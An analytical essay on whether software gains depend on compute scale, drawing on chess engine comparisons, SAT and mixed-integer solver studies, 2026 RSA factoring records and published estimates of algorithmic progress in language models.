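Christiano gave his own reading of the evidence in the comments under Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which argues against forecasting advanced AI from the computing power of brains. Shulman had argued in those comments that growing compute drove much of AI's progress, partly by making different algorithms worth using. Charlie Steiner replied that a fixed chess engine's Elo rises only slowly as compute grows exponentially, so cheaper hardware need not be the main driver. Shulman answered that new algorithms also work badly on old hardware, which supported Christiano's view that much software work is adapting to new machines. Steiner asked for examples, since as far as he knew, modern Stockfish beat historical engines on equal resources, back to the point where computers lacked the memory to load it.

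Christiano responded with graphs Hippke had made for him, comparing Stockfish 8 with the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship. Modern software could have won that championship with about 50 times less compute than the winner used. With modern hardware, someone could have won it for far less than a thousandth of what the winner spent on compute. At the 1995 level of play, hardware had therefore contributed several times as much as software, even though investment in software had grown much faster.

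At the 2015 standard of play, the order reverses because, in Christiano's words, "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance." The algorithmic gain at that standard is enormous, if it can be defined at all. Elsewhere in the same comments, Vanessa Kosoy raised the extreme case, asking whether alpha-beta search could match AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, with any reasonable advantage in compute.

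Steiner was right on the narrow question, since a gain of 50 is far from working badly and Hippke's curves show the new engine ahead even on very slow machines. Shulman's broader point also has support, because the new engine's advantage was much smaller on those machines than at modern levels of play.

| Newer and older engine | Level of play | Years apart | Gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
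| Stockfish 8 and Fritz | 1995 championship | 21 | about 50 | 20% |
| Komodo 8 and Shredder 6 | ten-ply search | 12 | 36 | 35% |
| Komodo 8 and Deep Shredder 10 | 2013 smartphone | 8 | over 50 | over 63% |
| Stockfish 13 and Stockfish 3 | fast games, modern PC | 8 | 32 | 54% |

These pairs come from different years, so slower software progress in the 1990s could partly explain the lower yearly figure for Fritz. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the eight years between Deep Shredder 10 and Komodo 8 lie entirely within the 21 years between Fritz and Stockfish 8. If gains did not depend on scale, the total gain over the 21 years would be the more than 50-fold gain from those eight years multiplied by whatever engines gained in the other 13. Instead, the total was about 50-fold. Unless progress stopped for 13 years, or Silver's six games were badly misleading, the improvements helped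 less at the 1995 level.

Steiner then suggested a rough formula for why the answer changes with the question. Leaving out constants, let an engine's rating be

log(log(compute)) + time,

where the first term stands for hardware and the second for software. If compute grows exponentially with time t, the yearly improvement is 1/t from hardware and 1 from software. Hardware dominates early on and software later, although programmers never speed up.

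The same formula produces scale-dependent gains without any adaptation. Suppose new software adds a fixed amount δ to the rating at every budget. For the old engine to match the new one's result on a budget C, it needs a budget of C^(e^δ), so the gain is

C^(e^δ − 1).

With δ at about 0.405, the gain is the square root of C, which is 100 at a budget of 10,000 and 10,000 at a budget of 100 million. A fixed improvement in rating saves more compute at larger budgets simply because each further point takes more compute than the last. The formula is only a rough approximation, but Hippke's table shows the same general pattern.

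*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues for a stronger version of the adaptation hypothesis, in which each hardware generation partly resets the frontier of software and programmers soon find most of what that generation can do. Its example is the old Atari console, whose potential people exhausted long ago. An engineer is unlikely to get a modern game engine running on one. In chess, at least, programmers took longer. PCs from 1997 could have played at Kasparov's level, but it took about another nine years for programmers to write engines that did so on then-current machines.

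### Inflated ratings, memory and neural networks

Matches between related engines exaggerate the difference between them. Stockfish's developers played versions against each other and measured a gain of 631 rating points from version 3 to version 13, while an independent list that tests against many engines shows a gain of 379. In *Komodo 8 Announcement*, Komodo developer Larry Kaufman put the usual exaggeration at 20 to 25 per cent.

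Christiano's answer was to compare compute directly, by scaling one engine up or down until the two are well matched, and to check the result against the Elo figures. The factor of 32 for Stockfish 3 was measured this way, so self-play inflation hardly affects it. Hippke's ratings for Stockfish 8 at ever lower speeds are more vulnerable, because the engine played only itself. If self-play overstated each drop in rating by 25 per cent, the rating at 4,300 nodes per move would be about 2,180 instead of 1,903. The modern engine would then be stronger on slow machines than the table suggests, and its advantage there would shrink less than it appears to.

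A modern engine may also benefit from having more memory than old machines had. An engine keeps a hash table of positions it has already evaluated so that it doesn't have to search them again. Old engines ran with very little memory, and Christiano wanted the slowed-down modern engine to have no more than a machine of the period. Hippke gave Stockfish its default of 128 MB, which a 486 could have had but rarely did. According to Hippke, the table's size changes the engine's rating by only a few Elo points. That is plausible for slow machines, because an engine that searches fewer positions needs a smaller table. Stockfish's official advice, for example, is to use 16 MiB for ten-second games, 64 MiB for one-minute games and 192 MiB for three-minute games.

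Stored knowledge matters a little more. Complete tables for endgames with up to seven pieces occupy 140 terabytes and add about 50 points. Christiano preferred to leave out any such knowledge that would have required too much computation in the old engine's day. Hippke's matches between old and new versions of Stockfish used neither these tables nor libraries of opening moves.

One contributor to *The future of computer chess*, a forum discussion, drew a much stricter line, arguing that a real algorithmic advance should fit in 64 KB of program memory and 8 KB of working memory, and that anything larger may be hardware progress. Another replied that programmers in the 1980s had far better hardware than Alan Turing had in 1948, so by that reasoning software had not improved since 1948. The exchange is partly a joke, but it illustrates a real problem with the two-match design, which is that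 a program either fits in memory or doesn't, even though compute varies smoothly.

Neural networks make this problem worse. They learn to evaluate positions from huge numbers of games, and the training takes far more compute than a 1990s programmer could have bought. A commenter under Christiano's original post pointed to KataGo, a Go program that reaches a strong amateur level on a single processor core with almost no search. Older Go programs can't reach that level even on large clusters. The commenter attributed most of the improvement to hardware that made such networks practical, and argued that the experiment would be uninformative about AI unless it dealt with training.

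Stockfish adopted neural evaluation in 2020, which relies on compute that developers used before the game began. Christiano planned to avoid this issue by using an earlier version, as the comparison with Fritz later did. Hippke's other experiment used Stockfish 13, which has neural evaluation, so part of the factor of 32 may depend on that earlier compute. On the relevance to AI, Christiano had seen no evidence that neural network research behaves differently from other software research, and he thought returns in one field were at least some guide to returns in another.

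Neural engines are also the clearest case of software that suits bigger computers. In Hippke's tests, Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a neural network throughout, improved slightly more than traditional engines with extra compute and weakened more when compute was scarce. On a 200 MHz Pentium it reached a rating of about 3,000. Stockfish 8 matched that rating with roughly half the compute, so Leela's efficiency gain over Stockfish at that level was a factor of about 0.5. With enough compute, neural engines can overtake traditional ones.

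### Chess as a sample of software progress

Another commenter under Christiano's post raised the broadest objection, that chess is an odd choice because a long, smooth record of progress is itself a sign of an unusual problem. The commenter argued that people worked on chess for decades because progress was slow, and that it came from many small tricks, whereas in other fields a single paper can cut the compute needed by 20 orders of magnitude or make an impossible task easy. On this view, choosing chess because it is easy to measure means choosing a problem without breakthroughs.

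Christiano replied that he knew of very few such leaps on problems that people already cared about, and that machine learning is also a slow accumulation of little tricks. He thought the main difference between chess and image recognition was that progress in chess is still measured the same way, while image recognition has moved on to harder tasks. He also wanted similar studies of other problems, including factoring and the logic puzzles for which researchers have run a separate time-leap experiment.

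The two 3-SAT algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in October 2026 are an example of such a leap on a problem people had cared about for decades, but they save nothing at any usable size. The objection is strongest when the chess record is used to estimate how often breakthroughs happen, because a problem chosen for its steady history is a poor guide to that. It is weaker when the record is used to show that gains grow with compute. Nobody chose chess for that growth, and at least part of it comes from a search that branches less at every step, which is not unique to chess.

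## Solvers for logic, optimisation and factoring across hardware generations

Christiano wanted comparisons like his chess matches for other problems, and logic solvers make this possible because some programs from the 1990s still run. Boolean satisfiability (SAT) generalises 3-SAT by allowing clauses of any length. A SAT solver has to find variable values that make every clause true or prove that none exist. Engineers use these solvers for tasks such as checking circuit designs.

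### Six SAT solvers on two machines

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested three solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, running all six on both a 1999 Pentium III computer and a 2019 Xeon server. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 problems, called instances.

| Solver | Solved on the 1999 machine | Solved on the 2019 machine |
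|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| Siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

Fichte and colleagues compared a team of three new solvers on the old machine with a team of three old solvers on the new machine. The new solvers solved 94 instances on average, and the old ones solved 80. Each team solved 124 instances if we count those that at least one of its solvers solved. The researchers concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

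The full table also shows that new solvers gain more from new hardware than old solvers do, so the two kinds of progress are not simply additive. On the old machine, the best new solver solved 106 instances and the best old one solved 73. On the 2019 machine, they solved 195 and 93. Moving to the 2019 machine let the new solvers solve an average of 97 more instances each, compared with 27 for the old solvers, of which Grasp gained three.

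Counts of solved instances are vertical distances, which are a poor guide to efficiency, but the tie at 124 instances allows a rough conversion. Suppose the new machine is h times as fast as the old one. The three old solvers together solved 87 instances on the old machine and 124 on the new one. The new solvers solved 124 on the old machine, so the compute-equivalent gain at that level is h. On the new machine, the new solvers together solved 198, which is 74 more than the old solvers did. The faster machine had added only 37 instances to the old solvers' total. If each further factor of h added another 37, the old solvers would need h³ times the old machine's compute to solve 198. The new solvers needed h times, so the gain at that level would be h².

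If h is 20, which is only a guess, the gain is 20 at the lower level and 400 at the higher one. The clock speeds alone differ by a factor of about six. The extrapolation probably overstates the old solvers' performance, since the instances they had not yet solved were the harder ones.

### Signs of tuning for faster machines

Siege was the worst of the six solvers on the 1999 machine but the best of the three old ones on the 2019 machine. It was released four years after the older computer, so its programmer may not have had such slow hardware in mind. The three new solvers rank in the opposite order on the two machines. MapleSat19 had won the 2019 SAT Race, a competition for solvers, yet it solved 29 fewer instances than Glucose on the old machine. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, but they suspected strong tuning for modern hardware, along with the solver's data structures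 and its rules for learning and restarting.

MiniSat, a popular 2008 solver run outside the contest, solved 84 instances on the old machine and 178 on the new one. MapleSat19 therefore solved 17 more instances than MiniSat on the new machine and 7 fewer on the old one. The 2019 version of Lingeling, another solver, solved 70 instances on the old machine, down from 87 for the 2013 version. But it also solved fewer on the new machine, 179 compared with 186, so only part of its decline on the old machine could come from being better suited to fast hardware.

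The cleanest comparison uses solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote programs in the styles of several periods without any special hardware tricks. One uses the standard method of the early 1990s: it guesses a value for a variable, follows the consequences, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. It solved 6 instances on the old machine and 4 on the new one. With a preprocessor, which simplifies the clauses before the search starts, it solved 4 and 45. The preprocessor was useless on the slow machine and made a tenfold difference on the fast one. (A drop from 6 to 4 on a faster computer suggests that differences of two or three instances mean nothing.)

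Knuth also wrote a clause-learning solver, which finds the cause of each contradiction and adds a clause to avoid repeating it. Clause learning became the dominant method in the late 1990s. His program solved 31 instances on the slower machine and 98 on the faster one, and its advantage over the older method was also much larger there.

### How the choice of instances affects the result

Fichte and colleagues wanted instances that were neither too easy for new solvers nor too hard for old ones. They rejected a collection from 1992–93 because Glucose solved almost every instance in under a second. They also excluded recent competition problems, many of which were too big for the old machine. They chose 200 instances from competitions in 2009 and 2012, sampled so that most were of medium difficulty.

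The tie between the teams depends on that choice of problems. Most working solvers would have done well on the 1992 problems, while only new solvers on the new machine would have solved many of the largest modern ones. Leaving out the largest problems probably narrowed the gap between new and old solvers on the 2019 machine, where the new ones were already close to the maximum of 200. The interaction between hardware and software is therefore probably real, and perhaps larger than the table shows.

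The choice of instances, by contrast, could have helped the new solvers on both machines. The instances are several years newer than the old solvers but older than the new ones, and developers have widely used this set for tuning. The old team also lacked BerkMin, a successful solver of its day, because the surviving copy would not run on a modern operating system.

Fichte and colleagues decided against an open call for entries because they thought it would lead developers of modern solvers to optimise for old hardware, which would distort the picture for the old solvers. That is a sensible worry for a fair historical contest, but an open call would also show whether programmers had missed improvements on slow machines. Without one, we can't tell how much better than 106 a solver could do on the 1999 computer.

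### Harder problems and missing times

Speed-ups can also depend on how difficult the problem is when the hardware hardly changes. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace compared the best times on problems that appeared in consecutive SAT competitions between 2007 and 2011. The organisers used the same processors in the first two competitions and broadly similar ones in the third. The figures below show the later time as a percentage of the time two years earlier. Random problems change with each competition, so for these Grace compared problems of the same type, using the time within which the easiest quarter were solved.

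| Best time in the earlier contest | Repeated industrial and handcrafted problems | Random problem types |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 83% | 157% |
| 1 to 100 seconds | 74% | 45% |
| Over 100 seconds | 58% | 12% |

The gain seems to grow with difficulty, but some of this may be a statistical effect. Solving times depend partly on luck, so a problem on which the solvers were unlucky in the earlier contest falls in the slow group and tends to look faster next time, even if the solvers haven't improved. A problem on which they were lucky falls in the fast group and tends to look slower, which could be why the easiest random types took 57 per cent longer two years later. The pattern in the random results also disappears if we use the time for three-quarters of the problems instead of one quarter.

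These averages leave out problems that no solver finished in the earlier contest, where the gains may be largest. The same report reproduces solving times collected by João Marques-Silva, one of Grasp's creators. The best time for one instance fell from 41 seconds in 1994 to 1.2 seconds in 1996, a 34-fold improvement. Another fell from 1,805 seconds to 0.11, or about 16,000-fold. A third had not finished after 3,000 seconds in 1994 and took 0.01 seconds in 1996, a gain of at least 300,000-fold that an average requiring two finished times would miss. Marques-Silva chose the examples to show fast progress, and the hardware is unclear, so they are weak evidence about typical problems.

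From 1994 to 2008, no solver in these records finished the instance c6288 within the time limit. A study that keeps only solved problems would also drop this instance, although its users had seen no progress.

### Linear and mixed-integer programming

Linear programming finds the cheapest or most profitable plan when the costs and limits are all weighted sums of the quantities to be chosen. In mixed-integer programming, some of those quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of planes an airline assigns to a route. Companies have bought software for these problems since the 1980s, so there is a long series of dated versions that anyone with the licences can run on the same machine.

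Robert Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind the solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, tested CPLEX versions released from 1991 to 2007 on 1,852 real mixed-integer problems. He had started with 2,791 and removed duplicates, many problems that were too easy and a few that were too hard. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* summarises his results as speed roughly doubling every year. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) quotes a later estimate of a 780,000-fold gain between 1991 and 2015, excluding hardware improvements, or about 76 per cent a year. It attributes the gain to better preprocessing, heuristics and linear programming inside the solver, and to cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out fractional solutions.

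*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that Bixby was heading Gurobi when he did the analysis and had an incentive to show a lot of progress. Removing easy problems could also have raised the average gain, if easy problems improve less. But the time limit on each run lowered the average, since the older solvers presumably hit it more often. If a test stops the old solver after 10,000 seconds and the new solver takes 10, the recorded gain is 1,000-fold, even if the old solver would have needed much longer to finish.

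In a more independent comparison in 2022, Thorsten Koch and colleagues ran solvers from around 2001 against those of 2020. They found that computers had become about 20 times faster on these tasks, while algorithms had improved about ninefold for linear programming and about 50-fold for mixed-integer programming. The mixed-integer gain equals 23 per cent a year, far below Bixby's rate, though the comparison leaves out the 1990s. Koch and colleagues warned that individual results varied enormously and that the averages considerably understate algorithmic progress, because new solvers finish many problems in seconds that the old ones cannot finish in any reasonable time.

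So a 50-fold gain describes problems that could already be solved in 2001. The gain is larger for problems that couldn't be solved then, but the experiment doesn't measure it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, puts the combined gain from hardware and software since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude. Koch and colleagues' averages multiply to about 1,000, at the bottom of that range.

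Textbook operation counts would have been a poor predictor of which optimisation method worked best. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports that the ellipsoid method, which has a polynomial worst-case guarantee, never performed well enough in practice. Researchers got their best results by replacing it with new versions of the dual simplex method, which has no such guarantee.

### Where the 43,000-fold figure comes from

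People who argue that software has outpaced hardware often say that algorithms became 43,000 times faster between 1988 and 2003. The figure comes from the mathematician Martin Grötschel, and a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers made it widely known. It describes one production-planning problem, which would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and programs of 1988 and took about a minute by 2003. Of that 43-million-fold speedup, hardware accounts for a factor of about 1,000 and software for the remaining 43,000.

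Grace calculated from Grötschel's numbers that software speed doubled every year until 1997 and then rose 2.1-fold a year until 2003. Nine years at the first rate and six at the second give a speed-up of about 44,000-fold, so the arithmetic is correct. Grace also thought that Grötschel had very likely chosen the example to show a large speed-up. For a class of linear programs, Bixby reported speed-ups of 3,300-fold from software and 1,600-fold from hardware over a similar but unstated period before 2004. The software speed-up on Grötschel's problem was therefore about 13 times as large as on that class. Bixby also reported little further progress on the class from 2004 to 2011.

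Another reason not to apply the figure to other problems is that a problem that takes 82 years has much more room for improvement than a short one. A problem that took one second in 1988 would have to finish in 23 millionths of a second to show the same gain, and the program would probably need longer than that to read the input.

### What Grace's six domains hold fixed

Grace concluded in 2013 that algorithmic gains in six domains had been 50 to 100 per cent as large as hardware gains. That range combines quite different kinds of measurement.

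| Domain | Measure of progress | Same problems throughout? | Same hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | solving time | yes, or the same type | nearly |
| Chess and Go | playing strength | no | on some rating lists |
| Factoring | digits in the record number | no | no |
| Physics simulation | effective computing speed | unclear | removed by estimate |
| Mixed-integer programming | solving time | yes | yes |
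| Staff scheduling | quality of the best schedule | yes | no |
| Machine learning | accuracy | in some tests | no |

The table has seven rows because it splits Grace's operations research domain into mixed-integer programming and scheduling. Only the SAT and mixed-integer programming results come close to holding both the problem and the hardware fixed. Each year, the time needed to solve repeated SAT problems fell by about 19 per cent, while the time for mixed-integer programs fell by about half. Grace considered the SAT competitions the fairer sample because nobody had picked them after seeing fast progress.

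The physics figures need the most caution. According to one, algorithms improved the performance of magnetic materials simulations by seven orders of magnitude between 1970 and 1995, while hardware improved it by three. That estimate comes from a report that argued for funding such simulations.

Progress in factoring is measured by the size of the largest number anyone has factored. That record grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 by the time of Grace's report, or 5.5 digits a year. But the processor time used to set a record had risen about 10,000-fold since 1990, so the growth reflects this extra time as well as better methods and machines.

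### The factoring records of September 2026

Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. RSA encryption is secure only as long as nobody can factor numbers of the size it uses. In 1991, the company behind RSA published a series of numbers for people to try to factor. The best method known for large numbers is the number field sieve. It collects billions of pairs of numbers with useful arithmetic properties, a step called sieving, and then solves a very large system of equations built from them.

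The fastest factoring method depends on the size of the number. PrimePages' *Factorization of RSA-130* (1996) reports that the number field sieve factored a 130-digit number in a fraction of the computer time that the older quadratic sieve took for a 129-digit number. The quadratic sieve is still competitive for much smaller numbers.

In February 2020 a French and American team factored RSA-250, an 829-bit number. Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that the computation took 2,700 core-years (years of work for one processor core), including 2,450 for sieving. The record stood until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored the 862-bit RSA-260. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit RSA-896.

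Lu and Weis both used AI coding agents to adapt CADO-NFS, the free program behind the 2020 record, to graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out many calculations at once, but neither found a better algorithm. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that Lu described the work as performance engineering of a known method and estimated that it had cut the practical cost of sieving about tenfold. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* says Weis reported no significant speed-up of the algorithm itself.

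The numbers differ in size, so a comparison needs an estimate of how much harder each one is. Leaving out a correction that fades slowly as N grows, the sieve's work on a number N is proportional to

exp(1.923 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

| Number | Bits | Year | Estimated work, RSA-250 = 1 | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-768 | 768 | 2009 | 0.16 | under 2,000 core-years |
| RSA-250 | 829 | 2020 | 1 | 2,700 core-years |
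| RSA-260 | 862 | 2026 | 2.6 | 13 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 | 2026 | 6.7 | about 30 GPU-years |

By this estimate, RSA-896 was 2.6 times as hard as RSA-260 and took about 2.2 times as much GPU time. The two efforts were therefore about equally efficient, and the RSA-896 record came mainly from using more hardware. The larger change came between 2020 and 2026. With the 2020 program and processors, RSA-260 would have needed roughly 7,000 core-years, so each GPU did the work of about 500 cores. That ratio isn't a compute-equivalent gain, because a GPU does far more arithmetic than a core and costs far more.

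### New effort or new hardware?

Progress on these records had slowed long before 2026. *New record in the area of prime number decomposition* lists 512 bits in 1999, 663 in 2005 and 768 in 2009, and anticipates that 1,024-bit keys will become similarly vulnerable within a decade. Instead, the record rose by only 61 bits in that decade, possibly because interest faded after the prize challenge closed in 2007. The two results of September 2026 then added 67 bits, 33 with the first and 34 with the second.

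But the software had also improved. RSA-250 was about six times as hard to factor as RSA-768 but took less than twice as many core-years. *New Record Set for Cracking Encryption Keys* reports that the 795-bit record of 2019 took much less computation than earlier records or Moore's law had suggested, and credits algorithmic advances.

Using GPUs was not a new idea either. *Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units*, written when the record was 768 bits, had moved one step of the method to a GPU and left the memory-intensive sieving on ordinary processors. Lu moved the sieving and the equation-solving to GPUs as well.

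A different program gives some idea of how much newer GPUs contributed. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, which runs the quadratic sieve entirely on a GPU, factors a 100-digit number in 51 seconds on an H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, and in 140 seconds on an A100, from 2020. If Lu's program behaves similarly, GPUs from the year of the previous record would have been about a third as fast, still enough to make the port worthwhile. The main obstacle to an earlier port would then have been the programming effort, which AI agents had since greatly reduced. The inference is weak because factoring a 260-digit number takes far more memory than factoring a 100-digit one, and Lu's system of equations had 656 million rows.

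Access to hardware also mattered. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, notes that both records ran on idle GPUs. Weis used up to 2,048 of them for ten days. Lu put the market price of the smaller computation at about $414,000, which few academic teams could have spent on a factoring record.

Programmers had neglected GPUs, and there is no sign yet that the gain from using them is specific to 860-bit or 900-bit numbers. A port to GPUs might also cut the cost of sieving tenfold at 512 bits, in which case the improvement would be scale-invariant. Running the 2020 and 2026 versions of CADO-NFS on the same challenge numbers, from 512 to 829 bits, would show whether it is. All but the largest of those runs would cost much less than the records did.

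## Statistical estimates from published AI models

Most estimates of algorithmic progress in AI rely on published results, because retraining a decade of large models would be very expensive. Researchers can rerun an old SAT solver, by comparison, for almost nothing. The data for each AI model are its date, training compute and test score. One method tracks how the least compute used to reach a fixed score changes over time. The other fits a scaling law with an extra term for the date.

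### The least compute that reaches a fixed score

With the fixed-score method, a researcher picks a past result, finds later models that matched it, and plots their training compute against their dates. On a logarithmic compute axis, the slope of the falling line gives the rate of progress. In the parallel-curve test, the drop in compute is the horizontal distance between the old and new curves at one level of performance.

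Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown used this method in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), with the score of AlexNet, the leading image-recognition network of 2012, as the fixed target. They re-implemented popular open-source models and found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute, which means the requirement halved about every 15 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites a faster result from Hernandez and Brown's paper. In translation, a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 model with 61 times less compute, a halving every six months.

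The 44-fold gain applies at AlexNet's compute budget and accuracy. The method doesn't measure the gain at other scales or assume that it is the same there. By 2019 the leading image models used far more compute than AlexNet had, so the figure describes progress at a much smaller scale than theirs. If gains in image recognition grow with scale, a lab with a large compute budget in 2019 would have gained more than 44-fold over the methods of 2012.

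According to Epoch AI, the estimated pace of algorithmic progress in image recognition depends heavily on the score chosen as the target. Early models can reach an easy score just by using more compute, so algorithms seem to have contributed little. They might need arbitrarily large amounts of compute to reach a hard score, so algorithms seem to explain nearly everything. The chess matches had the same problem.

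A line through only a few models can also give absurd results. Anson Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI cites GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, in a year. Ho treats such cases as outliers and looks at the median across many lines.

As with any abandoned target, the line also goes flat once researchers stop trying to reach the old score cheaply.

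### A scaling law with a time term

In their 2022 study, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted one statistical model, based on scaling laws, to many image-recognition results, so they did not have to choose a score. According to Ho and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every nine months. They attributed 25 to 70 per cent of the improvement to better algorithms, 30 to 55 per cent to more compute and 10 to 30 per cent to more data.

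*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out that the statistical approach in effect averages over all possible thresholds to get a single growth rate. It needs a lot of data and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right. A single rate also cannot differ between small and large compute budgets.

Ho and colleagues, including Erdil and Besiroglu, then applied the approach to language models. They collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers, plus 25 they evaluated themselves, and had enough information to use 231. They measured performance by loss on three standard text datasets, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. About 80 per cent of the models with known training compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOPs.

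Their starting point was a scaling law that separates the number of parameters, N, from the number of training tokens, D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss and E is its floor. The second term is the error from having too small a model, and the third is the error from having too little training text. To represent better algorithms, Ho and colleagues made both errors shrink with the publication date Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

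L = E + (A/N^α) · e^(−p(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · e^(−q(Y − Y₀)).

The numbers p and q determine how fast the errors shrink. The main version sets E to zero because it could not be estimated well from the data. Including E hardly changed the estimated pace.

Scale invariance enters through α and β, which are the same in every year. Suppose a model comes out t years after the reference year. Reference-year algorithms would reach the same loss with N · e^(pt/α) parameters and D · e^(qt/β) tokens. Since training compute is about 6ND, the compute-equivalent gain is

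e^((p/α + q/β)t).

Neither N nor D appears in this expression, so the gain after t years is the same for models of every size. This follows from the form of the formula, whatever data it is fitted to. If α or β changed with the date, the gain would also depend on compute.

In the published version, Ho and colleagues estimated q at 0.038 and β at 0.030, with p close to zero. The ratio q/β is about 1.27, so better algorithms increased the effective amount of training text about 3.6-fold a year. That halves the required compute every six and a half months. When they refitted the formula to resampled data, the median halving time was 6.1 months. The median across all the versions of the formula they compared was 7.5 months. They summarise these results as a halving about every 8 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of around 2 to 22 months.

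### What the 22,000-fold figure means

A halving every 7.5 months compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. Ho and colleagues start in 2014 because the earliest model in their data with known training compute dates from that year. The uncertainty also compounds. Over the same nine years, a halving every 22 months gives a gain of about 30-fold, while a halving every 2 months gives about 10^16-fold. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fastest estimates.

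The 22,000-fold figure comes from extending a yearly rate across nine years and applying the result to every compute budget. No pair of models in the data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues warn that this extrapolation neglects scale dependence, because some techniques may stop helping as models grow, some recent ones may do little on small budgets, and older designs such as the LSTM can be more efficient than the Transformer at small scales. Epoch AI likewise advises against naively applying the fitted formula to small training budgets. Gundlach and colleagues, who later used experiments to break the gain into parts, estimate that it could be only 20-fold at 10^16 FLOPs.

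Ho and colleagues also searched the same data for models that matched the score of a reference model, and found a slower pace. The compute required to match Megatron-LM, a large Transformer from 2019, halved every 11.7 months. For a second reference model, ALiBi, it halved every 16.6 months. Both halving times fall within the wide interval, but over nine years they would give gains of about 600-fold and 90-fold, respectively.

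The fitted rate of progress also depends on how one counts text that a model trains on more than once. Ho and colleagues tried five ways of counting, one of which showed no statistically significant progress. They give reasons to distrust that version, mainly that it treats the hundredth pass over a text as equal in value to the first. Still, their data leave the pace of progress quite uncertain even before scale is considered.

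### Testing for changing exponents

Three of Ho and colleagues' alternative formulas allow for the possibility that algorithms might improve the exponents. One gives Transformers their own exponents. Another attributes all progress to exponents that change over time. The third includes both changing exponents and the usual scale-invariant progress. To compare formulas, they left out one model at a time, fitted each formula to the rest and predicted the omitted model's loss.

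In the first version of the paper, the formula with progress only in the exponents predicted about as badly as formulas with no progress. The formula that allowed both scale-invariant progress and progress in the exponents had the same average squared error as the main formula, 0.0486, but nearly all of the progress it estimated was scale-invariant. Ho and colleagues concluded that the effect of changing exponents was negligible.

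This is reasonable evidence against a large, steady improvement in the exponents. It is much weaker evidence against scale dependence in general, because a tie means there was not enough data to distinguish the two formulas. An exponent could also change abruptly when one architecture replaces another, rather than gradually over time. The closest test of this is the formula with separate Transformer exponents, which predicted slightly worse than the main one. But it was fitted to few non-Transformer models with large compute budgets. When Ho and colleagues fitted their main formula to the non-Transformer models alone, the estimate was too noisy to establish any progress.

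Ho and colleagues modelled the Transformer as reducing the whole loss by a fixed percentage, which they estimated at 5.4 per cent. They converted this into a compute-equivalent gain of 8.4 at 10^22 FLOPs and 9.6 at 10^25. The gain seems nearly the same across this thousandfold range of compute, but the formula allows little variation, because an equal percentage reduction in loss at every budget, with shared exponents, produces a nearly constant gain.

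Calculating a gain directly from two published scaling laws gave a more scale-dependent result. The two laws, Kaplan and Chinchilla, differ in how they divide compute between model size and training text. Switching to the newer Chinchilla rule reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.25 at the scale of GPT-2 and 1.6 at the scale of PaLM, a much larger Google model. The first version of the paper reported these gains as 1.75 and 4, so their size is less certain than their increase with scale.

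### Why time and scale are hard to separate

The largest training runs have grown almost every year, so the newest algorithms have usually been used with the most compute. If every model lay exactly on that trend, no statistical method could separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of more compute.

Suppose the best model's score rises by 3 points a year while its training compute rises tenfold. The tenfold increase in compute might account for all 3 points, with no improvement in algorithms. Or it might account for only 1 point, with better algorithms supplying the other 2, which is equivalent to a 100-fold increase in compute every year. Every frontier model would have the same score under either explanation.

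Comparing smaller models with frontier models from the same year helps researchers estimate how much additional compute improves performance. But to find out whether the gain from better algorithms depends on scale, they also need to know how older algorithms perform with large amounts of compute, and early researchers did not have enough compute to test this.

Some apparent algorithmic progress could come from the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM widening as compute grows. The exponents that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, allow a rough estimate of this effect. They imply that the Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as the Transformer's training compute to the power 0.39. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute doubled about every six months, or grew fourfold a year. At that rate, the gain at the frontier would grow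 1.7-fold a year, and the compute needed relative to the LSTM would appear to halve about every 15 months, even without any algorithmic advances after the Transformer.

A formula like Ho and colleagues' has no term for an advantage that widens with compute. Fitting it therefore attributes the widening either to the date, through p and q, or to larger models and more text, through the exponents α and β. Growth in the gain from one year to the next tends to affect p and q, while differences between small and large models of the same year tend to affect α and β. The final rate could therefore be too high or too low.

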